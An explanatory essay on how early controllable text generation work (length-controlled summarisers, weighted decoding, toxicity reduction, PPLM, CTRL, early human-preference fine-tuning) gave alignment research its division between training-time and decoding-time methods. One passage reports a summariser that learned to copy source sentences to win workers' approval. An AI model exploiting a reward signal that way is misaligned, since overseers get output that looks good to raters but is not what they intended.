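# How controllable text generation research gave AI alignment its division between training and decoding methods

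## Language models, decoding and what steering meant before RLHF

Controllable text generation is the branch of natural language processing that tries to make a language model produce text with a chosen property, such as a positive tone, a given topic or the absence of insults. The early methods discussed here date from 2016 to 2021. AI alignment, as applied to language models, tries to make them behave as people intend, for example by following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. The two fields overlap a good deal, and both divide their methods in nearly the same way. Some methods train the model further, while others leave it unchanged and intervene as it generates text.

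Many recent alignment papers separate methods that train a model from methods applied at inference, when the finished model is run. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, put traditional alignment methods into two categories: reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and inference-time alignment. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) divides defences against harmful requests into training-time and inference-time methods. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, cover only methods that avoid training, and they give practical reasons why the distinction matters. Fine-tuning requires data and computing power, it can overwrite what the model learned earlier, and nobody outside the company can do it to a proprietary model whose parameters are secret.

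Alignment papers first sort methods by whether they act in training or at inference, though they could just as well group them by the harm they prevent or by where the feedback comes from. They may have inherited this division from controllable text generation, and at least one paper explicitly acknowledges that source. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, splits the ways of getting aligned output into "training-stage and inference-stage approaches" and credits the split to a 2024 survey of controllable text generation by Liang and colleagues. That is only one citation, though, and alignment researchers could also have reached the division independently, since people train a model before they run it and anyone listing the places to intervene would arrive at these two. Choosing between these explanations requires some idea of what the early researchers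 were doing, which in turn requires some technical background.

### From probabilities to text

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. (A real model would also leave a little for tens of thousands of other tokens.) Suppose "all" comes next. The model then runs again on the longer text and now gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the pair "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Carrying on in this way gives a probability to any text x whatever:

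p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The network's last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two tokens whose logits are 2 and 1, softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 1 to the second logit makes the tokens equally likely. In general, adding a constant c to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by e^c, which is why so many steering methods work by adding something to the logits. Dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature changes how sharp the distribution is. The original logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.62 and 0.38 at a temperature of 2.

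Decoding turns these probabilities into text, and there are several ways to do it. Sampling draws the next token at random according to its probability. Greedy search always takes the most probable next token, but this can miss a more probable text. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.4, while token B has probability 0.4 and its best continuation has 0.9. Greedy search picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.24, missing one of 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step and choosing the best at the end. If it kept two, it would find the more probable text in this example.

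Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that the most probable text is not the best text for open-ended writing. They prompted GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced that February, with the start of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 partial texts kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full distribution avoided the repetition but produced incoherent text, including "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a garbled interview about lunch. They attributed this second failure to the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together likely enough that one is eventually sampled and derails the text.

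The usual fix is to exclude the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, so the set shrinks when one continuation is obvious and grows when many are plausible. In the textbook example, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps "all", "the" and "your" (0.92 together), drops "that", and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

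Decoding rules don't change the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The same GPT-2 writes gibberish or passable prose depending on the rule applied after training. Such results probably made decoding look like a promising place to intervene for other purposes too. Holtzman and colleagues already expected later work to "combine training-time and inference-time solutions", so the vocabulary existed in 2019. They were trying to solve repetition, a problem unrelated to human values.

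Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters instead. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, adjusts them so that the model gives high probability to a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, selected body of text, which shifts the probabilities towards it. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) showed this effect in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They cut sentences from the web in half, gave GPT-2 the first halves as prompts and sampled 25 continuations of each. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, rated at least one continuation as toxic for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. The figure was 23% for a model fine-tuned on non-toxic documents and 77% for one fine-tuned on toxic documents.

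### Measuring fluency and distance

Steering can ruin the text, so papers on it usually measure the damage with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. Researchers commonly use low perplexity as a proxy for fluency because broken text tends to be improbable under a good model.

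Low perplexity is an unreliable sign of good text. In the GPT-2 experiments of Holtzman and colleagues, human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Text from greedy search had a perplexity of only 1.50, but about 74% of the passages ended in a loop. Sampling from the full distribution scored 22.73, and nucleus sampling scored 13.13. They concluded that the perplexity of generated text should be close to that of human text, and that a lower value is a bad sign.

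A second weakness is that perplexity can miss a loss of fluency that human readers notice. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method for steering GPT-2 with a small classifier during decoding. The paper used perplexity while noting that others had questioned it, and its own results support that doubt. When PPLM steered single samples towards a sentiment, average perplexity barely changed (42.1 before, 41.8 after), but human ratings of fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. A claim from this period that a method steers "without loss of fluency" is therefore of little value unless the reader knows whether people or an automatic metric judged the fluency.

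Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the other quantity that comes up often, measures how far a new distribution has moved from an old one. It is the average, under the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old. If the base model (the model before any steering) gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, a shift to 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of about 0.02, and a shift to 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of about 0.37.

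### What "control" meant for a model that only continued text

GPT-2 was only pretrained. Someone who typed "Write a cheerful paragraph about potatoes" might well have got the next exercise on a worksheet, since that is a plausible continuation in web text. Models learn to treat such a sentence as a request through instruction tuning, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as further training of a base model on instructions paired with suitable responses. Without it, a user could still influence the output by choosing the opening words. But Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), who trained the model in *CTRL* on text with labels in front, thought that prompts gave only "a rough guide or starting point".

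So control meant controlling the continuation's sentiment, topic, length or toxicity. Given the prompt "The potato", unsteered GPT-2 wrote about cauliflower and combo breads, while Dathathri and colleagues wanted text about the potato that was positive, negative or scientific. Human judges found the target topic in only 11.1% of the unsteered samples and the target sentiment in only 19.3%.

Toxicity was the attribute closest to what alignment researchers would later worry about, and using a bigger model did not eliminate it. Gehman and colleagues gave the same inoffensive prompts to both models and measured a toxicity rate of 50% for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and 48% for a GPT-2 with well under a billion. They also warned that automatic detectors overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". This matters for all the methods of the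 period because, in practice, the attribute they controlled was whatever a word list or a classifier could score from the text alone. Those scores did not cover whether an answer was true or whether a request should be answered at all.

### The problem in symbols

Pretraining supplies p(x), the probability of a text. The user wants p(x|a), the probability of a text given that it has attribute a. Bayes' rule connects them:

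p(x|a) ∝ p(x) × p(a|x)

Here p(a|x) is the probability that text x has the attribute, as estimated by a classifier, and the sign ∝ means that the products must be rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the base model gives three possible continuations probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the classifier puts their chances of being positive at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09, which rescale to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The second continuation is now the most likely, because the base model gives the most positive one such a low probability. The p(a|x) term favours text with the attribute, while p(x) keeps the text close to ordinary language.

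The sum is easy to compute for three continuations but infeasible for real text. CTRL's vocabulary has roughly 250,000 tokens, so there are about 10¹⁰⁸ possible texts of just 20 tokens, too many to score. There are two obvious ways around this.

One approach is to learn p(x|a) directly, by training on text that has the attribute or on text labeled with it. The developer does the extra work before any text is generated and must decide in advance which attributes to support. Keskar and colleagues used this approach.

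The other is to keep p(x) and bring in the score while generating, one token at a time:

p(next token | text so far, a) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × p(a | text so far + next token)

This version needs no new training of the base model, and PPLM approximates it. The formula is exact only if the last factor is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, and a classifier trained on whole reviews may predict this poorly from half a sentence. This version also adds computation at every step, while the first route adds almost none once training is over.

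### RLHF and best-of-n

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the attribute with a general judgement of quality. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give each response a single score that fits those choices. In the standard formulation, which Hanneke and colleagues set out, the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores: a difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference and a difference of 3 to 95%. A second round of training then tunes the language model to maximise

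average reward − β × (KL divergence from the base model)

The second term is the KL penalty, and a smaller β lets the tuned model move further from the base model. Without the penalty, tuning can produce odd texts that an imperfect reward model scores highly. Dathathri and colleagues had the same problem with their classifiers, and they too added a KL term to keep the output close to that of unmodified GPT-2. The distribution that maximises the RLHF objective also resembles Bayes' rule, since it is the base model's probability times a weight that grows with the reward.

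Best-of-n uses a reward model without tuning the language model. It draws n responses from the base model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. It can only choose among responses the base model already writes. Hanneke and colleagues give a bound showing that if a good response turns up with probability γ, then (1/γ) × ln(1/ε) samples are enough to include at least one with probability 1 − ε. For a 95% chance, that means about 30 samples when one response in ten is good and about 3,000 when one in a thousand is, and the reward model still has to score a good one highest. Dathathri and colleagues ran much the same procedure as a baseline in 2019, with an attribute classifier in place of the reward model. Picking the best of several samples from unmodified GPT-2 raised the share with the right sentiment from 19.3% to 41.5%, but the share on the right topic only from 11.1%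 to 15.8%. They attributed the larger gain to the fact that GPT-2 already writes, for instance, negative sentences fairly often.

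## The first papers to set training against decoding

*Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders* (Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues, 2016) compared four methods for summarising a news sentence to a chosen length, and classed two as "decoding-based" and two as "learning-based". Over the next five years, researchers working on chatbots and on toxic text made a similar division. They did not all divide methods the same way, because each group had its own test for which type a method belonged to.

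### Summaries of a chosen length

The summariser was an encoder-decoder, a pair of networks in which one reads the source sentence and the other writes the summary a word at a time. Kikuchi and colleagues trained it on about 3.6 million opening sentences of news articles, each paired with the article's headline. Such a model stops when it produces a special end tag, so the length of its summaries depends on the headlines it was trained on. A user cannot request a shorter summary, for example to fit a small screen.

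The cruder decoding-based method, fixLen, gives the end tag a score of minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The model keeps writing until the text exceeds the desired length, and the program then replaces the last word with the end tag. The other decoding-based method, fixRng, lets the model stop anywhere between a minimum and a maximum length. If a partial summary in the beam search ends too early, the program discards it, and if one runs over, the program replaces its last word with the end tag. Because fixRng discards many candidates, it needed a beam of 30 partial summaries, while the other methods needed 10.

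The learning-based methods train the network to take the target length as an input. At every step, LenEmb gives the decoder a learned vector for the number of bytes remaining (a byte is one letter of plain English text). If the target is 30 bytes and the first word is "kwan", the decoder next receives the vector for 26. LenInit supplies the target only once, by setting the decoder's initial memory to a learned vector multiplied by the target length. Kikuchi and colleagues thought the network could learn to subtract a fixed amount from this memory with each word.

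They tested all four on 500 news documents using ROUGE-1, which measures the single-word overlap between a summary and human-written summaries.

| Method | Type | ROUGE-1 at 30 bytes | ROUGE-1 at 75 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixLen | decoding-based | 14.34 | 25.87 |
| fixRng | decoding-based | 13.83 | 26.01 |
| LenEmb | learning-based | 14.23 | 26.73 |
| LenInit | learning-based | 14.31 | 25.87 |

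At 75 bytes, LenEmb beat fixLen by a small but statistically significant margin, while LenInit only matched fixLen. At 30 bytes, Kikuchi and colleagues found no significant difference between the training and decoding methods. They suspected this was because the training data contained few examples of such severe compression. Its headlines averaged 30% of the length of their source sentences, whereas a 30-byte limit required about 15%.

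This is a modest win for training, but the comparison doesn't fully separate training from decoding. The decoding-based methods can't exceed the length limit, so to make the comparison fair, Kikuchi and colleagues also imposed a hard limit on LenEmb and LenInit, using fixRng's beam search with no minimum length. LenEmb scored 26.73 with this decoding rule added to its special training, and 26.42 with ordinary beam search.

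"Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders" (2016) sorted its methods by whether they control length "without changing the model itself". This test was easy to apply in 2016 because the decoding-based methods left the network unchanged, while the learning-based ones gave it a new input and trained it to use that input.

Both kinds of method predated Kikuchi and colleagues, who credited a 2015 summariser by Rush and colleagues with suppressing the end tag and took the idea of an additional input from earlier dialogue systems. They also cited a machine translation system with a control for politeness. Mairesse and Walker (2008) had already drawn a related contrast in *Trainable Generation of Big-Five Personality Styles through Data-driven Parameter Estimation*, between statistical generators that score many possible outputs and newer techniques that learn to control style without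 producing the extra outputs. In modern terms, that contrast is closer to best-of-n versus training than to decoding versus training, but it would still be rash to call Kikuchi and colleagues the first to make the distinction.

Not everyone who built on their work kept the division between training and decoding. Bian, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Controllable Length Control Neural Encoder-Decoder via Reinforcement Learning*, credited them with the first learning-based models for length, and described earlier practice as ignoring the end tag or truncating the output. But they classified length-control models by whether the network receives the whole length once, as in LenInit, or the remaining length at every step, as in LenEmb. This distinction was more useful for their purposes because they found that models like LenEmb hit the target length more precisely but usually produced worse sentences.

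### Weighted decoding and conditional training

The best-known early decoding method came from a poetry program. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, let users adjust a poem's style with sliders for alliteration, cursing, sentiment and so on. For each word w that might come next, the program computed

score(w) = score of the text so far + log p(w | text so far) + λ₁f₁(w) + λ₂f₂(w) + …

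Each f is a feature of the word, and each λ is a weight that the slider sets. The feature for cursing, for example, is 1 if the word is on a list of curse words and 0 otherwise. A weight of 3 on that feature multiplies the odds of each curse word against each word not on the list by e³, or about 20, and a weight of −3 divides them by the same factor. The formula resembles Bayes' rule written in logarithms, with the weighted features in place of the classifier's log p(a|x).

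*Hafez* used no classifier. All eight of its features came from word lists and simple rules, such as the square of a word's length. Ghazvininejad and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate poems made with different slider settings, fitted a curve to the ratings for each weight, and moved the default weight to the curve's peak. When 29 users compared poems from the old and new defaults, they preferred the new ones in 59% of cases. So by 2017 researchers were using human ratings to adjust a system's decoding while the network's parameters stayed fixed, which makes it hard to say that decoding methods involve no learning.

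In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues called this technique weighted decoding and compared it with conditional training. In conditional training, the developer labels each training example with the attribute and gives the model the label as an extra input, so that a user can set the label when generating text. To their knowledge, nobody had systematically compared two general-purpose control methods across several attributes before. They tried to control how often a chatbot repeated itself, how specific its replies were, how closely they related to the other person's last message, and how many questions it asked.

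Conditional training was best at controlling questions. See and colleagues counted a message as a question if it contained a question mark. They trained the chatbot with eleven settings from 0 to 10, where a setting of 7 corresponded to a part of the training data in which 70% of messages were questions. Raising the setting from 0 to 10 increased the share of messages with questions from 1.40% to 97.72%. Weighted decoding needs a feature of single words, so to control questions with it they had to reward or penalise words such as "what" and "how". A positive weight could produce "Who? When? How?", while a negative one discouraged harmless remarks such as "I'm learning how to knit".

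Weighted decoding also broke down when See and colleagues raised the weight too far. They rewarded rare words to make replies more specific. When told that someone was studying law, the uncontrolled chatbot replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a weight of 3, it added a sensible follow-up question. With a weight of 7, it wrote "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and with a weight of 10, it produced a string of rare words from several languages. At a large enough weight, rarity counts for more than almost any difference in log-probability, so the score ranks words almost entirely by rarity. The weight at which replies stopped making sense also varied from one message to the next, so no single value was safe. Conditional training gave a narrower range of specificity, but its replies made sense throughout that range.

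It had failures of its own. The chatbot barely learned to connect the label with how closely a reply related to the previous message, and it didn't learn to control repetition at all, because the training data contained too few repetitive examples. See and colleagues could force both attributes with weighted decoding. They noted other practical differences too:

- Conditional training requires retraining and labelled examples, while weighted decoding requires neither but slows down generation.
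- Conditional training can use an attribute of a whole sentence, provided that it comes in discrete categories. Weighted decoding has to work word by word, but its features can take any value.

Overall, they concluded that learned control is "safer", because a model can learn to satisfy the label and stay appropriate at the same time. Their evidence is mostly the nonsense that weighted decoding produces at high weights, and their human evaluation supports the conclusion less than one might expect. They tested 28 configurations, including the uncontrolled baselines, with over 100 crowdworkers for each. Every crowdworker chatted with one configuration for six turns and then answered questions about qualities such as its fluency and how engaging it was. But for most attributes they had already picked one method using automatic measures, so the crowdworkers judged only conditional training for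 question-asking and only weighted decoding for repetition and relatedness.

Specificity was the only attribute for which people judged both methods, and weighted decoding did better. In a separate test, crowdworkers chose the more interesting of two conversations, one with a specificity-controlled chatbot and one with a chatbot that controlled only repetition. They chose the specificity-controlled chatbot in 75.5% of comparisons when it used weighted decoding at a moderate weight, and in 56.2% when it used conditional training at about the same level of word rarity. In the main evaluation, though, the weighted decoding chatbot lost some fluency and sense. Calling conditional training "safer" seems right if the user might choose a bad weight, but the results don't show that it is better when the weight is good.

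The most engaging chatbot used both methods, with conditional training for questions and weighted decoding to reduce repetition. It matched the engagingness score of a recent chatbot competition's winner, which had roughly twelve times as much training data. However, the two methods interfered with each other. The penalty on repeated word pairs blocked phrases such as "do you", so the setting that should have produced only questions produced them 79.67% of the time. See and colleagues raised this to 99.54% by leaving the penalty out of the beam search and applying it only to rank the finished candidates.

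Their criterion differed slightly from that of Kikuchi and colleagues. They asked whether a method requires changing the training or acts only at test time, which concerns the developer's procedure more than the model. They cited Kikuchi and colleagues as a source for conditional training, not for the division between training and decoding methods.

### Toxic text and unchanged parameters

Gehman and colleagues drew the distinction in the way closest to modern usage. After measuring how often GPT-2 produced toxic text, they tried to reduce the toxicity with "data-based" methods, which pretrain the model further, and "decoding-based" methods, which change the generation strategy "without changing model parameters". They said their motive was that further training costs money and decoding methods are easier for most practitioners to use.

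The simplest data-based method in RealToxicityPrompts was domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), which fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 150,000 non-toxic documents, the least toxic 2% of a web corpus. Attribute conditioning (ATCON), a form of conditional training, put a marker for toxic or non-toxic in front of each document in a random sample and trained GPT-2 further on the result. During generation, it put the non-toxic marker in front of every prompt.

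Two of the decoding-based methods act directly on the vocabulary. Word filtering sets the probability of any word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero, much as fixLen does with the end tag. Vocabulary shifting is weighted decoding again. It adds a number to each token's logit according to how strongly the token is associated with non-toxic text, but Gehman and colleagues learned the associations from labelled documents instead of writing a list. They also tried PPLM with a toxicity classifier.

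The table gives the share of non-toxic prompts for which a method produced at least one toxic continuation, as judged by Perspective API.

| Method | Category | Non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | none | 48% |
| DAPT | data-based | 23% |
| ATCON | data-based | 44% |
| Vocabulary shifting | decoding-based | 39% |
| Word filtering | decoding-based | 43% |
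| PPLM | decoding-based | 17% |

The categories barely predict which methods work. Data-based methods range from 23% to 44% and decoding-based ones from 17% to 43%. Compute looks like a better predictor. DAPT and PPLM both used a lot of compute, and PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. The training documents may also explain ATCON's poor result more than the markers do. Only about 2% of documents in the corpus counted as toxic, so a random sample of similar size would have contained roughly 3,000 of them, which gave GPT-2 little opportunity to learn what the toxic marker meant.

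PPLM's first place is doubtful as well. Because it was so slow, Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt from it, against 25 from every other method, which gave it fewer chances to produce something toxic. If all prompts were equally risky, 17% over 10 continuations would become about 37% over 25. Because some prompts are riskier than others, the rise would be smaller, so the comparable figure lies between 17% and 37%, a range that includes DAPT's 23%. Gehman and colleagues also ran PPLM on a larger version of GPT-2 and restricted it to the ten most probable tokens at each step, while the other methods used nucleus sampling.

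Later results point the other way. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) repeated the measurement on the same kind of prompts with a still larger GPT-2, and reported all figures over 25 continuations. Unsteered GPT-2 produced something toxic for 52.0% of prompts. PPLM barely changed that, at 51.8%, while DAPT lowered it to 36.0%. Liu and colleagues had to retrain PPLM's classifier to fit the larger model and were able to test it on only 1,000 prompts, so this doesn't prove that the earlier result was wrong. But these papers contain results that could be used to argue either that decoding beats training or the reverse.

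Vocabulary shifting shows that a method can leave a model's parameters unchanged and still require computation for training, even though saving computation was a motive for decoding-based methods. Gehman and colleagues froze GPT-2's parameters, which makes the method decoding-based by their definition. They then trained the table of associations on toxic and non-toxic documents, using the same number of passes through the data as for DAPT, and had to run the frozen model throughout. Of the three decoding-based methods, only word filtering needed no training.

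### The two-way statements of 2020 and 2021

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), which appeared in the same month as *RealToxicityPrompts*, presents a method that uses a small language model as a classifier to guide a larger one. It broadly divides methods for controlling text generation into "training or fine-tuning a model directly" and "using a discriminator to guide generation", where the discriminator is an attribute classifier.

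This version of the division fits Krause and colleagues' own method better than the field as a whole. They put *Hafez* among the discriminator methods, although it used word lists and hand-written rules. Word filtering and fixLen would have no obvious place, since they neither train a model nor use a discriminator. Krause and colleagues were presumably thinking of their nearest rivals, label-conditioned models such as CTRL on one side and PPLM on the other.

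Their list of training methods includes CTRL and a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which was an early use of what people now call RLHF. Gehman and colleagues also cited that paper as part of the research on controlling language models. So by 2020, researchers in controllable generation had already classified an early form of alignment's main training method under their own categories. This shows that the two literatures were in contact before RLHF became standard, but not that alignment researchers read those categories and adopted them.

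Liu and colleagues stated the division in the form closest to current usage. They wrote that "two directions have emerged" since pretrained models arrived, "training approaches and decoding-time approaches". They counted their method, DExperts, as decoding-time because it adds the difference between two tuned language models' logits to the base model's logits. They gave two reasons for preferring decoding-time approaches: training needs computing power that most researchers no longer have for the largest models, and training approaches can only steer towards an attribute, not away from one.

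The argument about cost was sound for academic researchers, who could not afford to retrain GPT-3. The other argument is true of the training approaches that Liu and colleagues had just listed, fine-tuning on wanted text and conditioning on control codes, but not of training in general. The limitation came from training only on good examples. RLHF lowers the probability of responses with a low reward, so someone who wants less of a behaviour can give it a low reward.

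The influence of these papers on one another is only partly documented. Gehman and colleagues cite neither Kikuchi and colleagues nor See and colleagues, so they probably arrived at the division without them. *GeDi* and *RealToxicityPrompts* came out too close together for either to be a likely source for the other. *DExperts* has a much clearer link to *RealToxicityPrompts*. It shares three authors with the earlier paper and uses its prompts, its measure of toxicity and its version of DAPT. The record up to 2021 therefore contains one clear case of the division passing from one paper to another and several of apparent rediscovery, which is some evidence that the division was easy to think of.

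### Where the tests disagree

These papers use four different tests. Kikuchi and colleagues asked whether a method changes the model. Gehman and colleagues asked, more narrowly, whether it changes the parameters. In their arguments about the resources a method needs, See, Gehman and Liu and their colleagues considered whether someone has to do more training. Krause and colleagues asked whether a discriminator guides the generation. Applying all four tests to the same methods gives the following results.

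| Method | Anything inside the writing model changed? | Its parameters changed? | More training needed? | Discriminator used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixLen, word filtering | no | no | no | no |
| LenEmb, conditional training, DAPT, ATCON | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Vocabulary shifting | no | no | yes | no |
| PPLM with a toxicity classifier | yes | no | yes | yes |
| GeDi | no | no | yes | yes |
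| DExperts | no | no | yes | no |

The first three tests give the same classification for every method that Kikuchi and colleagues compared, so the researchers didn't need to choose one test. The tests give different results for PPLM, which changes the model's internal representations during generation but leaves its parameters unchanged. By the 2016 wording, PPLM arguably changes the model, yet everyone classed it as a decoding method. GeDi and DExperts are also decoding-time methods, but "decoding-time" doesn't mean "no training" for either, because each requires fine-tuning a language model other than the one that generates the text.

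The parameter test classifies these cases most clearly. A training-time method changes the parameters of the model that writes the text, while a decoding-time method leaves them unchanged and alters how the next token is computed or chosen. This can be checked by comparing the model's parameters before and after. However, the label no longer indicates how much computation a method needs, and a decoding-time method may just defer that computation until the model generates text. At the speeds Gehman and colleagues reported, generating 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts would take about 14 hours with plain GPT-2 and about 40 days with PPLM.

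## Control codes and conditional training

In September 2019, Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce released CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters. They had trained it from scratch on text with labels in front, which they called control codes. Users could choose among about 50 codes when generating text. See and colleagues had tried conditional training on one chatbot, but Keskar and colleagues used it for all of pretraining.

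Putting a label in the input was an established technique by then. In 2016, Sennrich and colleagues marked sentences with the desired level of politeness for a machine translation system, and in 2017 Ficler and Goldberg conditioned a generator of film reviews on properties such as sentiment and length. CTRL's advantage was that its labels took almost no work to produce, because Keskar and colleagues based them on where the text came from. Amazon reviews got the code "Reviews", out-of-copyright books got "Books", and posts from a Reddit forum for scary stories got "Horror".

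### How CTRL learned its codes

Keskar and colleagues cut 140 GB of text into sequences of a few hundred tokens and put the source's code at the start of each. Some sources also had secondary codes. A review could carry "Rating:" and a value from 1.0 to 5.0, and a page from the open web carried its own web address. The training loss was the usual one for a language model, except that every prediction also depended on the code c:

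loss = − sum of log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

The model learns to use the code because it makes the next token easier to predict, even though nothing in this formula rewards the model for obeying it. Suppose that half of the training texts beginning "A knife" are reviews and half are horror stories, and that the next word is "is" in 40% of the reviews and 4% of the stories. A model without the code does best by giving "is" a probability of 22% every time. Given the code, it can predict 40% for reviews and 4% for stories, which lowers its average loss on whether "is" comes next from 0.53 to 0.42.

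Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe what an ordinary model has to do without the code. If f is the source of a text, then

p(next token | text so far) = sum over f of p(next token | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far)

The model has to infer the source from the text so far, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit can push it into writing like Reddit. A control code lets the user choose the source instead.

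### The same prompt under two codes

Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL the prompt "A knife" with two different control codes. With "Horror" in front, it wrote a scene with a weeping spider that included the line "Her scream was the only sound I heard besides her sobs". With "Reviews" in front, it wrote "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0 and a remark about a husband who cuts up his own meat. The parameters and the prompt were the same both times. CTRL had learned what the codes meant during training, and the user chose which one to apply at generation.

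The prompt is optional. "Reviews Rating: 5.0" alone produced praise for a hair product, and "Reviews Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy case. These examples are persuasive, but Keskar and colleagues did not measure how often CTRL's text matched its code.

They also used the codes in the opposite direction, to guess which source a given text most resembles. CTRL supplies p(x|c), the probability of text x under code c, so Bayes' rule gives

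p(c|x) ∝ p(x|c) × p(c)

Keskar and colleagues gave every source the same prior probability p(c), because using the sources' actual shares of the training data favoured the largest ones too heavily. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", the top three sources were Reddit's forums for legal advice, personal finance and frugal living. Punctuation alone could change the ranking. "Global warming is a lie." was matched most closely to a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was matched to one where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers warned that the method measures how closely a text resembles each source, not whether the text is true. The method still shows that a model trained to write text for given labels can also work as a classifier, an ability that *GeDi* used a year later.

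### Human preferences as a control method

The same month, a team at OpenAI published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They wanted to make reinforcement learning practical and safe for tasks that only people can judge, but two of their four tasks were standard exercises in controllable generation. In one, the model continued a passage from a novel in a positive tone, and in the other it continued the passage with vivid description. The remaining two tasks were summarisation.

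They started from a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and, for the style tasks, first fine-tuned it on books. The rest of the procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-2 wrote four continuations of each passage, and paid workers picked the best one.
2. A second copy of GPT-2, with a new final layer, became the reward model. It learned to give each continuation a score r such that softmax over the four scores put a high probability on the workers' choice. If the chosen continuation scored 2 and the others 1, 0 and 0, for example, that probability would be 0.61.
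3. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the parameters of the original GPT-2 over two million sampled continuations, raising the reward minus a KL penalty. The workers judged only style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

With 5,000 comparisons, workers preferred the tuned model's text to the original's for 88% of passages on the positive task and 86% on the descriptive one. Using 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. Ziegler and colleagues also tuned a model to maximise the score of a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which is effectively an attribute model. Workers preferred the model tuned on human choices to the classifier-tuned one 77% of the time. The classifier's score was therefore a poor substitute for these workers' preferences, although the comparison somewhat favours the human-trained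 model, since workers from the same company supplied its training data and judged the result.

Summarisation went less well. The model learned what the workers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers intended. After 60,000 comparisons, it mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet workers preferred its summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the workers were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to judge accuracy.

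Later in 2019, Dathathri and colleagues listed Ziegler and colleagues' work among current methods for controlled text generation. Their table compares it with CTRL and presents PPLM as the alternative to both. (The table lists the tuned model at 345 million parameters, not 774 million.) It describes CTRL as a model of p(x|a) and the tuned model as one of plain p(x), because the tuned model has no control code to set. Someone who wants gloomy text from a model tuned to be cheerful therefore has to tune another model.

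Ziegler and colleagues placed their work in a line of research that applies reinforcement learning to language. Researchers in controllable generation later classified it as work on control.

### Fixed codes and the cost of changing them

Dathathri and colleagues conceded that CTRL produces high-quality text because it is trained directly to model p(x|a). They objected that the developer has to fix the codes in advance and then train a very large model. Zandie and Mahoor (2021), in *Topical Language Generation using Transformers*, similarly complained that such models are "restricted to the codes in the dataset". Both groups were promoting their own decoding methods.

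CTRL's codes were less fixed than this suggests, because users could invent web addresses. Keskar and colleagues made up a CNN address about a US president meeting the British prime minister and changed only the year. CTRL wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. But a web address can only convey what web addresses contain, such as an outlet, a topic or a date. A developer who wanted a code for politeness would have had to label text for politeness and train the model again. The objection is basically right, and Castillo and colleagues still regard it as a major problem in 2026. They call it "pre-committing". A developer who picks a few signals by hand and later needs another has to restart the whole training process.

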